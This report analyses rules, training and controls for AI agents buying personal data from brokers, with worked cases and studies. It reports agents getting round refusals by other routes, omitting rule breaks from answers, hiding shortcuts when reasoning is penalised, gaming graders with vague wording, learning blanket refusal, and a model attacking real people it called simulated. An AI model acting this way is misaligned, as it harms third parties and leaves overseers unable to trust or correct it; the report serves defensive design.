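The approval rule leaves the decision to a person who knows the purpose and can take responsibility for it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, comes close to this in *Data protection and privacy risks*, which suggests that developers can make agents ask a human for permission when they need personal data. The ICO also describes an agent that buys automatically up to a spending limit, but that limit alone would allow a $0.22 address search. The Regulatory Review's *A Modern Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI* proposes letting consumers forbid their agents to make certain agreements without explicit consent. Spain's regulator, the AEPD, treats human approval as one of several possible safeguards,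 according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*. Ventirozos and Shardlow propose a weaker rule, that the buyer should know when an agent is buying data, from whom and at what cost.

Only the necessity rule, which resembles European data protection law, requires the agent to consider the person in the record. The ICO says organisations shouldn't give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The Spanish guidance applies a "need to know" principle, according to NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance*. Both regulators address organisations, so their advice doesn't cover a private person looking for a cousin. In the United States, the National Consumer Law Center's *What states can do to regulate data brokers* urges states to use their own credit reporting laws now that the CFPB has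 withdrawn its proposal. Such laws could require a listed purpose for more kinds of records, though that is a looser test than necessity.

The ban is the easiest rule to follow because the agent doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. The principal can still buy the record themselves, which takes longer and leaves time for second thoughts. The nearest published rule is OpenAI's instruction that its models refuse requests for private information about people. In one OpenAI (2025) example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and card details of everyone at a company. The model should decline to share the private details and suggest another way to start the conversation. But the model may list estate agents with their contact information, so this rule is much narrower than a ban.

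### Seven cases

The rules give different answers in these hypothetical cases:

1. A woman wants the current address of a cousin she last saw in 2009.
2. A man tells the same story, but the "cousin" is a former girlfriend who is hiding from him.
3. A landlord wants to know whether a flat applicant's previous landlords ever evicted her.
4. A sales team wants the work emails of purchasing managers at 500 companies.
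5. A reporter wants to know whether a city councillor owns land that she voted to rezone.
6. An agent negotiating to buy a house wants to know the seller's income and debts.
7. A man wants to buy his own file because he suspects it contains mistakes.

| Case | Lawful-purchase rule | Approval rule | Necessity rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cousin | Allow | Allow if she approves | Allow contact details only | Refuse |
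| Stalker | Allow, if the agent believes him | Allow if he approves | Allow, if the agent believes him | Refuse |
| Landlord | Allow a tenant-screening report | Allow the report if the landlord approves | Allow only the parts relevant to the tenancy | Refuse |
| Sales team | Allow emails and home details | Allow, after 500 approvals | Allow work emails only | Refuse |
| Reporter | Allow a full profile | Allow if the reporter approves | Allow the ownership record only | Refuse |
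| Negotiator | Allow an income estimate but not a credit report | Allow the estimate if the principal approves | Probably refuse | Refuse |
| Own file | Allow | Allow if he approves | Allow | Allow, unless it names relatives |

The necessity rule gives the most sensible answer in every case except the stalker's. These cases are meant to show how the rules differ, so this result doesn't measure the rule's accuracy. The result also assumes that the agent applies the rule well, and this rule is the hardest of the four to apply.

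The law mostly settles the landlord's case. Tenant screening is a permissible purpose for a consumer report, but the terms of a cheap people-search record forbid this use. The difference matters to the applicant because she has a legal right to dispute errors in a consumer report, and EPIC points out that errors in brokers' files can wrongly deprive people of housing.

In the sales team's case, the agent needs a specific purpose. The ICO warns that organisations could define purposes broadly enough to cover anything their agents might do. A purpose of "sales" would justify buying almost any fact about a customer, while "offering packaging to purchasing managers at these 500 companies" would justify much less.

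#### Buying the other side's finances

An estimate of the seller's income would be useful to the negotiator, buying it is probably lawful, and the agent can state its purpose truthfully. But if the estimate helps the buyer get $5,000 off the price, the seller loses $5,000. If both people count equally, buying the estimate creates no net gain to set against the seller's loss of privacy.

A buyer negotiating for a house may reasonably look up what the seller paid for it, because that fact is about the house and most sellers would expect a buyer to check it. The CFPB's withdrawn proposal would have treated the seller's income differently, limiting such data to legitimate purposes like a mortgage approval, according to Reg Report's *Proposal would block data brokers from selling sensitive personal data* (2024).

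Proposals to make agents more loyal could make this case worse. A Stanford HAI brief calls for a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. Such a duty would help if an agent favoured its developer's business partners over its user. But a perfectly loyal agent with no other limits would buy the seller's income estimate for $0.05. PYMNTS's *Bill to Regulate AI Agents Surfaces in US Senate*, about Senator Mark Warner's draft bill, similarly treats privacy as a question of how users can keep their own information confidential.

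#### Buying your own file

Buying your own file seems harmless but is often unnecessary. The volunteers in The Markup's investigation got their Acxiom files by asking for them. However, Stanford HAI found that many brokers in California obstruct such requests, so a purchase might be quicker. It would also show you what other customers see when they look you up.

The purchase won't correct the file. He still has to ask the broker to change it, and mistakes may already have spread to other companies. Stanford (2026) notes that inaccurate information persists long after someone detects it.

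Even with an exception for a principal's own data, a strict ban on data about third parties would block the purchase of the principal's Whitepages record, because it lists relatives and associates. The agent also has to know that the principal is the person in the record. Otherwise, a stalker could get his former girlfriend's address by pretending to be her.

### An agent can't check a stated purpose

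The woman looking for her cousin and the man looking for his former girlfriend can send the same message. The agent could ask for the cousin's maiden name or an old family address, but a former partner may know both. It could ask for documents, although they are easy to forge and many honest relatives wouldn't have any.

Whether to allow the search then depends partly on what proportion of people who tell this story are dangerous. Suppose a successful search is worth $100 to an honest relative but causes $200,000 of harm when the person asking is dangerous. Allowing all such searches does more good than harm only if fewer than about one in 2,000 of these people are dangerous. Both amounts are invented, and nobody knows the real proportion. A small change in the estimate could reverse the decision, so an agent shouldn't be confident in either answer.

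The woman wants to get in touch with her cousin, so a better option may be to pass on a message without revealing the address. The Salvation Army's family tracing service in the UK finds the missing relative, then shares contact details only with that person's permission. An agent could use a similar intermediary, and the cousin could decide whether to reply.

Sending a message through an intermediary doesn't remove the danger entirely. A message from a stalker can be frightening, partly because it shows that somebody found the recipient. The intermediary also has to keep the address secret from the principal, which an agent can't do reliably if the principal can read its history. Still, under the necessity rule, an agent should try an intermediary before buying an address for someone whose story it can't check.

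### Approval becomes a habit

The approval rule doesn't stop a bad principal, because the stalker will approve his own purchase. Even a good principal may stop reading the requests.

The largest test of whether people catch an agent's dangerous requests comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who reviewed an AI agent's commands before they ran. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

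An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real users of Claude Code also approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

People supervise agents better when they get fewer requests and can understand them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. People who reviewed every action, described in plain language, blocked these seven 59.6% of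 the time. They did much better than the coding testers but still allowed about two in five.

Yan also tested whether letting people set rules in advance would help. Each person in one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about.

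For private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". The agent read the bank transactions of 17 of them (49%), compared with 12 of the 34 people (35%) who reviewed every action. Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules, so the groups weren't perfectly comparable. The private information also belonged to the users, who might be even less careful with a stranger's address because they wouldn't bear the consequences.

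Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what would happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

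For a sales team, one approval for the whole list would probably work better than 500 separate ones. The request could be to buy work emails for 500 purchasing managers, use them for this offer, and not buy home details. Anthropic's data gives some support for this, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they want a different result rather than because they notice a risk, but they do seem to read them.

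A principal's refusal has to cover the information as well as the purchase. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the principal refuses to let the agent buy a home address from Whitepages, the agent shouldn't look for the same address at another broker.

### A ban leaves other routes open

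The ban stops the agent from helping the stalker, but it also blocks the cousin, the reporter and the sales team. Some of them can buy the record themselves. Others may switch to a tool with fewer limits that would let them buy the full profile. A developer that refuses every purchase also loses the chance to offer an alternative, such as passing on a message.

An agent may not need a broker to profile someone. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person entirely from openly searchable online sources. It matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost when answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and locations. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them as highly accurate, and their median estimate of the human work each represented was 30 hours.

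In one case the agent worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which contained an abbreviation of the street name and the house number. The volunteer didn't think the address was recorded anywhere on the internet. A ban on purchases would not have affected this search. A ban could even lead an agent to use more intrusive methods. One of OpenAI's examples of bad behaviour in the Acme case is an agent that collects employees' names from LinkedIn, guesses their email addresses and sends messages to see which ones bounce. Buying 500 verified work email addresses would be less intrusive than guessing and testing them.

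*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a threat from strangers who combine information that people published for harmless reasons. Their motives range from harassing someone to learning more about a shopping site's customers. The obvious remedy is to make the rule cover obtaining personal data by any means, not just buying it. An agent barred from buying a private person's home address would then also be barred from deducing it.

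Refusing can still be worthwhile, just as a locksmith can reasonably refuse to open a stranger's door even if another locksmith might agree. We don't know how much refusing helps, because nobody has measured how many people would look for another tool after an agent refused a purchase. Determined stalkers probably would, but someone who is merely curious about a neighbour might give up.

### Limits by data, number and role

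A developer could combine the rules. For example, an agent could buy work email addresses without approval, ask before buying home addresses, and never buy location histories.

Some states already restrict sales by type of data. Maryland, Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut prohibit the sale of precise location data, according to *Data Brokers Face Rising Regulatory Pressure From States*. Virginia's ban took effect in July 2026 and Connecticut's in October. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* bars customers from using agents to build profiles based on people's protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. A limit by type of data would settle the negotiator's case if it covered income and debts. It is less useful for home addresses, which are dangerous to reveal for only a few people.

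Limits on how many people an agent can look up are meant to prevent bulk collection. The lawful-purchase rule treats an agent like a human buyer, even though an agent could look up 50,000 people in the time a human takes to look up a few. A cap of ten home addresses a month would hardly affect someone tracing relatives, but it would stop an agent from compiling a large list. The cap should depend on the type of data, since 500 work email addresses are less worrying than 500 home addresses. No cap protects the stalker's former girlfriend, because he needs only one address.

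The data subject's role can justify either more or less access. The public has a reason to know that the councillor owns the rezoned land because she voted on the rezoning. Her job may also make her a target, so the reporter's agent should buy the ownership record without her mobile number or her children's names. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between officials' office and personal phone numbers, and a model that withholds a personal number can still help the user contact the official through their office.

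States have tried to protect people in some jobs. Gizmodo's *Feds propose crackdown on data brokers selling sensitive personal information* reported that New Jersey police officers were suing more than 100 brokers for failing to remove home addresses and other information as state law required. Brokers have challenged that law under the First Amendment, and EPIC has filed a brief in one of the appeals. A developer's own rule wouldn't face that challenge, because the First Amendment restrains the government.

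Limits based on a person's job miss many people who need protection. Someone hiding from a former partner may have no public role, and an agent can't tell from a broker's record that they are in hiding. A list of everyone in hiding would help, but it would also be useful to stalkers. It therefore seems safer to treat every private person as possibly at risk when an agent tries to buy a home address.

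### Keeping and reselling the data

A purchase that is reasonable today can cause harm later if the agent keeps the record. The Spanish regulator supports clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*. Keeping data "just in case" can breach the GDPR. For an agent that does several jobs, the regulator suggests keeping a separate memory for each, so that data from one job doesn't carry over to another. Turkey's regulator also lists the reuse of data across tasks as a risk, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and international authorities to agentic AI*.

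A simple default would be to delete the record when the task ends and keep only the answer. It works well for the landlord's agent, which might need to remember only that the check is complete. However, the right period varies:

- The sales team needs the emails until its offer ends, and then a short list of people who asked it not to write again.
- The reporter may need the ownership record for years, in case the councillor sues.
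- The woman will presumably keep her cousin's address if the cousin agrees to share it. Her agent can delete its own copy.
- The man needs his old file until the broker has corrected it, so that he can prove what it contained.

Deletion is harder once an agent has mixed bought data with other records. IAPP's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* reports that agents routinely combine customer records, transaction logs and enrichment data from outside suppliers. The sales team's agent would have to label each bought email address when it arrived, or nobody could tell later which ones to delete.

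Auditors also need a record of each purchase. A log that contains the whole profile would defeat the purpose of deleting it, and Inside Privacy notes that excessive logs create risks of their own. The agent could instead record the date, seller, price, purpose and names of the fields, without their contents. An auditor could then see that the agent had bought a home address for a sales campaign without learning the address.

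Resale is easier to limit, because none of the seven cases requires it. An agent that bought 2,000 Minerva profiles for $100 and sold them for $0.10 each would double its money and make its principal a small data broker. The agent also shouldn't give the profiles away or swap them with other agents. But the rule needs to let people share data within the original task, so that the reporter can show the ownership record to an editor and a salesperson can pass a customer's email to a colleague handling the same offer.

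## Training agents to keep the limit and checking that they do

An agent has to apply any of these limits thousands of times, mostly with nobody watching. Writing the limit into its instructions helps, but in PrivacyPeek each agent's exposure rate stayed above half its original level even with a detailed privacy instruction. A developer can also train the agent to keep the limit, then check what it buys.

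Nobody appears to have published a method for training agents to limit their purchases of personal data. In the closest work, researchers have trained models not to disclose data they already hold, and much of that work could also apply to purchases.

### From a written rule to practice tasks

Training needs a rule precise enough to score. Company rulebooks leave a lot to the model's judgement, so a developer would have to write something narrower. For example:

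- Work out which fields the task needs before looking at offers.
- Buy the offer that contains those fields and the fewest others.
- If every offer includes a sensitive detail that the task doesn't need, ask the principal.
- Don't get a detail some other way after deciding not to buy it.

The developer then builds practice tasks around a simulated broker. In one task, a sales agent needs a lead's work email, and the broker sells the email alone for $0.05 or a full profile for $0.22. If the narrower offer were always cheaper, the agent could learn to pick the lowest price without reading the field names, so the full profile should cost less in some tasks. In others, the agent should already have the answer in its files and need to buy nothing. A few tasks should require a full profile, or the agent may learn never to buy one. Pairs of tasks that differ only in their purpose are also useful,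 such as one for a courier who needs a home address and one for a salesperson who doesn't.

A grader, either a program or another model, scores each attempt. It should read the agent's tool calls (the requests it sends and the records that come back) as well as its final answer. PrivacyPeek showed that an agent can acquire more data than it needs without its answer revealing this. A forum post, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, describes a more deliberate case, in which an agent running on Gemini 3 broke an explicit rule in its instructions after a tool returned something unexpected, and left this out of its answer. Its reasoning showed that it had recognised both the rule and a way to comply.

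### Setting the penalty

The simplest reward counts completion and over-acquisition together:

Reward = C − λ × E

C is 1 if the agent completes the task correctly and 0 otherwise. E is the number of fields it obtained outside the minimum scope, and λ is the penalty for each one. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of the same form for shopping and messaging agents: task success minus λ times a measure of leaked information.

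Suppose an agent needs a lead's phone number. A narrow lookup finds it 80% of the time and returns half an unneeded field on average, because the seller sometimes adds one. A full people-search record contains the number 95% of the time, along with six unneeded fields. The agent can also refuse. These figures are invented, but they show what different penalties would do:

| Penalty per field (λ) | Average reward, narrow lookup | Average reward, full record | Reward for refusing | What the agent learns |
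|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.795 | 0.89 | 0 | Buy the full record |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 | Use the narrow lookup |
| 2 | −0.2 | −11.05 | 0 | Refuse |

The penalty has to fall between two values:

(difference in success rates ÷ difference in unneeded fields) < λ < (narrow success rate ÷ narrow unneeded fields)

In this example, the penalty must be between about 0.03 (0.15 ÷ 5.5) and 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5). With a lower penalty, the agent still scores highest by buying the full record, so its choice doesn't change. With a higher one, even a careful purchase scores worse than doing nothing. No penalty would make refusal the better choice if the narrow lookup never returned anything extra and the grader never made mistakes. A developer can therefore reduce the risk of teaching refusal by penalizing the agent only for unneeded fields that the seller listed in advance.

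Refusal may also be hard to undo. He et al. use a common training method in which the model attempts the same task several times, and attempts that score above the group's average become more likely. If the agent refuses every time, every attempt scores zero, so none is above average and there is nothing to reinforce. Lowering the penalty at that point won't help until the agent happens to try a purchase again.

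Sometimes an agent can buy only the full record, for example when a broker doesn't sell a roofer's licence status separately. With the same invented figures, buying it beats refusing only if λ is below about 0.16. By setting λ, the developer decides how much a stranger's privacy should count against the principal's task, and testing cannot settle that. The penalty should also vary by field, since a home address can do much more harm than a job title.

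The formula gives the agent no credit for asking its principal, so an agent trained on it would learn not to ask. An agent given full credit would ask about everything until people stopped reading the requests. Partial credit, given only when the rule calls for asking, seems about right.

Training can also reward an agent for stopping. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) trains research agents with a separate reward for each stage of a search. An agent earns 1.25 points for a search that retrieves the document it needs and 0.25 for one that tries the right kind of source but doesn't find the document. Once it has the document, it earns 1 point for stopping. A similar reward could teach a purchasing agent to stop once it has the phone number it needs.

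### Results from training models in privacy norms

The most detailed results come from a method called contextual integrity reinforcement learning, which dates from 2025. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, describes it in full. GPT-4 wrote 729 short scenarios in which an assistant has a task, such as sending an email, and a mixture of information about the user. Each scenario marks some details as required and others as restricted, but the model doesn't see these marks. It reasons about which details are appropriate to share, then writes the message, and a program scores the message by looking for keywords:

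Reward = share of required keywords present − share of restricted keywords present

A message in the wrong format scores −1. A model that shares everything scores zero (1 − 1), and so does one that shares nothing, so a model can score above zero only by telling the two kinds of detail apart.

Lan trained each model on 590 scenarios and tested it on 73 others. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, left out all the restricted details in 46.9% of its messages before training and 75.0% afterwards. The share that also included everything required rose from 29.7% to 48.4%, so more than half of the trained model's messages still included a restricted detail, left out something required, or both.

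Lan also used PrivacyLens, a benchmark that people annotated, with longer scenarios in which an agent uses tools. Its adjusted leakage rate is the share of helpful responses that disclose something sensitive. Leaving out unhelpful responses means that a model can't score well by refusing. The table compares the original models, the same models with a prompt to reason about contextual integrity, and the trained models:

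| Model | Fully correct messages, before and after training | PrivacyLens leakage, original | With the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5% → 73.4% | 52.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7% → 48.4% | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% → 62.5% | 38.9% | 31.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.5% → 50.0% | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.4% |

For three of the models, training reduced leakage much further than the prompt alone did. For Llama, most of the improvement came from the prompt. The models remained about as helpful as before. But roughly three in ten helpful responses still leaked something, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model from early 2025, leaked less with the prompt alone (25.4%). Lan tested frontier models only with the prompt and trained no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the training would help a current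 frontier model.

None of these studies covers purchases. Lan's models already have the information and decide what to pass on, and the agents in He and colleagues' study protect facts about their own users. Training on short synthetic scenarios also helped on PrivacyLens, which is quite different, and this is the most encouraging result for a purchase limit. It suggests that training on disclosure might carry over to buying, but this would need testing, because an agent that learns to keep a stranger's address out of an email could still buy that address.

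Lan regards training as a complement to outside filters that control what a model can see or send. *PrivAct* (2026) argues more strongly for training. It builds privacy preferences into the model because prompts and outside filters often need adapting to each scenario and give attackers more to target. For purchases, it makes sense to use both training and outside controls, since a wallet can block a payment whatever the model has learned.

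*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can also erode a model's privacy norms, even when the examples are harmless. The researchers trained versions of the same assistant on office tasks, giving each version a different degree of freedom to access information. The examples contained no privacy violations, but the version with more freedom did worse on privacy tests unrelated to office work. A company that fine-tunes a model to be a more proactive sales assistant could therefore undo the model's purchase limit even if the training data contained no bad purchases. The company would have to repeat the purchase tests after each round of fine-tuning.

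### What the agent may learn instead

#### The grader's blind spots

A model learns whatever raises its score, which may differ from what the developer wanted. He and colleagues measured the difference by creating pairs of tasks identical except for private facts about the user. In one shopping task, for example, the user's pension fund has collapsed in one version, and the user has a small side business in the other. An observer who sees only what the store sees then has to tell which version is real. They report an "advantage" that is 0 if the observer does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right.

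Training an agent not to mention private facts reduced its rate of mentioning them to 0.02 within 16 steps. But the observer's advantage stayed between 0.31 and 0.88, because the reward had taught the agent to use vague descriptions that still gave the facts away. An agent without this training gave a similar description when a user mentioned a spouse's gender transition, telling the store that the customer "is going through a personal transition". The advantage reached zero only after step 21, when the reward had taught the trained agent to stop answering the store's assistant, even though some tasks require that conversation.

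A purchase grader with a list of forbidden field names would have a similar weakness. If the list included "home address" but not "property owned", an agent could learn to prefer records labeled "property owned", which often reveal the same house. The grader should therefore judge what a record reveals, which is harder to automate than matching field names.

#### Other routes to the same data

If the reward penalises only the records an agent buys, the agent has no reason to avoid a free page that lists the same relatives, or to stop another agent from buying the address for it. Training makes these unpenalised routes more common because they score better, even if the agent doesn't intend to get around the rule.

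He and colleagues prove a general version of this for disclosure, showing that a reward covering only one channel can give the same score to an agent that leaks nothing and one that leaks everything through another channel. Their experimental results are consistent with this. On tasks that required talking to the store's assistant, their method cut the observer's advantage from 80.9 to 3.1 on a scale of 100, while task success rose from 58.6 to 83.8. The training method from *MosaicLeaks*, which scores only search queries, left the advantage at 86.3.

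Training should therefore penalise an agent for getting unneeded fields by any route, including through agents it has delegated work to. The grader would then also have to read those agents' tool calls, so training would cost more.

#### Hidden reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Google's experience suggests that it is a mistake to penalise bad reasons in that text, for example by taking points from a purchasing agent for writing that a record "could be useful later". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

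*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller account in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the features of solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves also became 26% more common, then for every 100 at the start, of which 11 went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 went unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

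Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. For purchases, developers should base the penalty on what the agent obtained and not on its reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful as evidence.

### What a purchase log should hold

Training won't prevent every bad purchase, so someone also has to look at what the agent buys. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, calls a system monitorable to the degree that its actions, outputs and other evidence show what it is doing and whether it is working as intended, according to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). For purchases, most of that evidence would come from a log with at least five entries:

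| Entry | What a reviewer can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Seller | Whether the principal approved this source, and whether its terms allow the intended use |
| Names of the fields | Whether the agent bought more than the task needed |
| Person, recorded as a code | How many records the agent has bought about one person, and about how many people |
| Stated purpose | Whether the purchase fits the principal's instruction |
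| Later use | Whether the agent used each field, passed it on or kept it after the task |

The wallet can record the seller and price automatically. Later use is the hardest entry to fill in, because the agent may copy a phone number into a spreadsheet and a different agent may read it a week later. Lahjouji and Colaco describe information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached when software combines the data with something else. A label reading "bought for the trade fair" would stay with the number in the spreadsheet, and the software could block other uses or at least log them.

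A reviewing model can read every log entry, which a person can't do. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier agent check another's actions and reasoning. A reviewing model could easily notice that an agent bought home addresses for an email campaign, or bought nine records about one woman in a week. It couldn't tell whether someone the principal calls a cousin really is one, because the log contains only the principal's account.

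Access to the agent's reasoning makes review more effective. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025) that a reviewing model caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. This worked even when the reviewer was the weaker model. The advantage may not last, however. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A purchase review therefore shouldn't depend on candid reasoning from the agent, and it can check the seller, data fields and price without it.

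If the agent writes the stated purpose of a purchase itself, penalising purposes that look bad could teach it to write better-sounding ones, much as Google's penalty reduced talk of shortcuts but not their use. It is safer to copy the purpose from the principal's instruction before the purchase and later compare it with what happened to the data.

### False alarms and the privacy of the log

Most purchases will probably stay within the limit, so even an accurate reviewer can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases, of which 100 break the limit. A reviewing model that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other purchases raises 585 alerts, of which only 90 (15%) are correct. If a person earning $20 an hour spends two minutes on each alert, checking them all takes 19.5 hours and costs $390. That is about $0.67 per alert, three times the price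 of a $0.22 record. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 140 alerts, nearly two-thirds of them correct.

These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that a company should care about false alarms at least as much as missed violations, especially if an alert stops the purchase. Blocking a search for a missing relative can do real harm, and people who see mostly false alarms stop taking alerts seriously.

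Selective alerts have some experimental support. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. One version asked for approval before every message, while another asked only when a separate model detected something sensitive. People using the selective version were better at identifying leaks and felt more in control. The warnings looked the same in every version, so their design doesn't explain the difference. However, as in Yan's experiment, the participants were protecting their own information.

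The log also creates a privacy risk, even if it leaves out the contents of each record. A list of everyone a lawyer's agent has looked up could reveal the witnesses in a case, and a reporter's list could reveal a source. Replacing names with codes reduces this risk while still letting a reviewer count purchases about the same person. Ordinary hashes aren't enough, since anyone with a list of names can hash them all and look for matches. A code that also depends on a secret key prevents this as long as someone other than the reviewer keeps the key.

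Lahjouji and Colaco point out that what an agent stores in one session can surface in another, sometimes for a different user, so the log should stay out of the agent's memory. If another company runs the reviewing model, that company may learn whom the principal is looking for. The reviewer should therefore receive coded entries and request a name only when it can't decide without one.

### Tests that the agent recognises

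Before releasing an agent, a developer would want to test whether it keeps the limit. But Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows an agent through a whole workflow, across all its data sources, under one privacy policy. A developer could build one from the practice tasks, using new brokers and names, but the agent might realise it was being tested.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In tests UK AISI reported in December 2026, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits, based on signs in the model's internal activity that test awareness influenced a particular choice.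 Such signs appeared in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

An agent that suspects a purchase test might buy only the work email, then buy full profiles when it works for a real sales team. It might instead buy more freely in the test because it assumes the people are invented. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident of the second kind. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

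Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Asking an agent whether it may buy a stranger's home address is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it buys. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. An agent that buys an invented woman's address because it thinks she isn't real could also mistake a real person for an invented one and buy their address.

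A developer could estimate the effect of test awareness by running the same purchase tasks with more and less obvious signs of a test. If the agent buys more data than allowed in 5% of the obvious tests and 15% of the realistic ones, the lower figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The developer could also check a random sample of real purchases. If a reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen log entries and finds no violations, the true violation rate is probably below 1%, provided that the log is complete and the reviewer would recognise a violation. Random checks don't require a convincing simulation, but they find a violation only after the agent has the record.

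## Controls in wallets, marketplaces and brokers' customer checks

A wallet, a marketplace or a broker can refuse a purchase before the agent gets the record, whatever the agent intends. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to collect leads' work emails for a trade fair, and the agent decides to buy one lead's Whitepages record, which includes a home address, for $0.22. The wallet is the first of the three that can block the purchase.

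### Spending caps and the number of people

Circle, the company that issues USDC, lets the owner of an agent wallet cap spending per transaction, day, week and month. If the owner sets no cap, the wallet can spend 100 USDC a month. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that launched x402, describes caps per session and per transaction in *Agentic Wallets*. Ordinary software enforces these caps, so they still apply if a web page has tricked the agent. A Circle customer must enter an emailed code to change a cap, but this offers less protection if the agent can read that inbox.

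A spending cap works well when the danger is losing money, but an agent limited to $5 a day can still buy 100 Minerva profiles a day, or 3,000 in a 30-day month. Circle's default cap of 100 USDC would cover 2,000 profiles.

Lowering the cap doesn't solve this. A daily cap of $0.25 would hold the agent to five Minerva profiles, but it would also block even one $0.28 match from People Data Labs and much of the agent's other work. The manager also can't tell from the price whether a purchase is personal data, because a people search costs about as much as other things an agent buys through x402. *Introducing Agentic.Market* (Prince and Organ, 2026) reported more than 165 million x402 transactions worth about $50 million, an average of roughly $0.30.

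A cap on the number of people the agent can look up fits the risk better. If the trade fair list has 20 leads, the manager could allow 20 people, and the agent couldn't look up more by finding a cheaper broker. The nearest existing control may be from Dakota, a payments company whose mandates can limit the number of payments in a period as well as their total value. Dakota also requires an overall ceiling before a customer adds a payee, because each new payee would otherwise have its own budget. A cap on people would likewise need to cover all brokers together, or an agent could look up 20 people at each of five brokers.

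The number of payments doesn't show how many people an agent has looked up, though. One search on Merit's storefront costs $0.15 and returns up to ten people, according to Tessl, so 20 payments could cover 200 people or only one. A wallet that only signs payments can't distinguish these cases, because it receives the amount and the recipient but not the name in the request. The software that sends the request and receives the answer has to count the people. AgentCash handles both the request and the payment, so Merit could probably add a cap on the number of people looked up.

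### Approved sellers and approval requests

An allowlist, a list of approved payees, can be much stricter. Circle can reject any transfer to an address that isn't on the owner's list, and Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* describes similar rules based on addresses and amounts. If the manager has approved only a seller of work emails, the Whitepages purchase fails.

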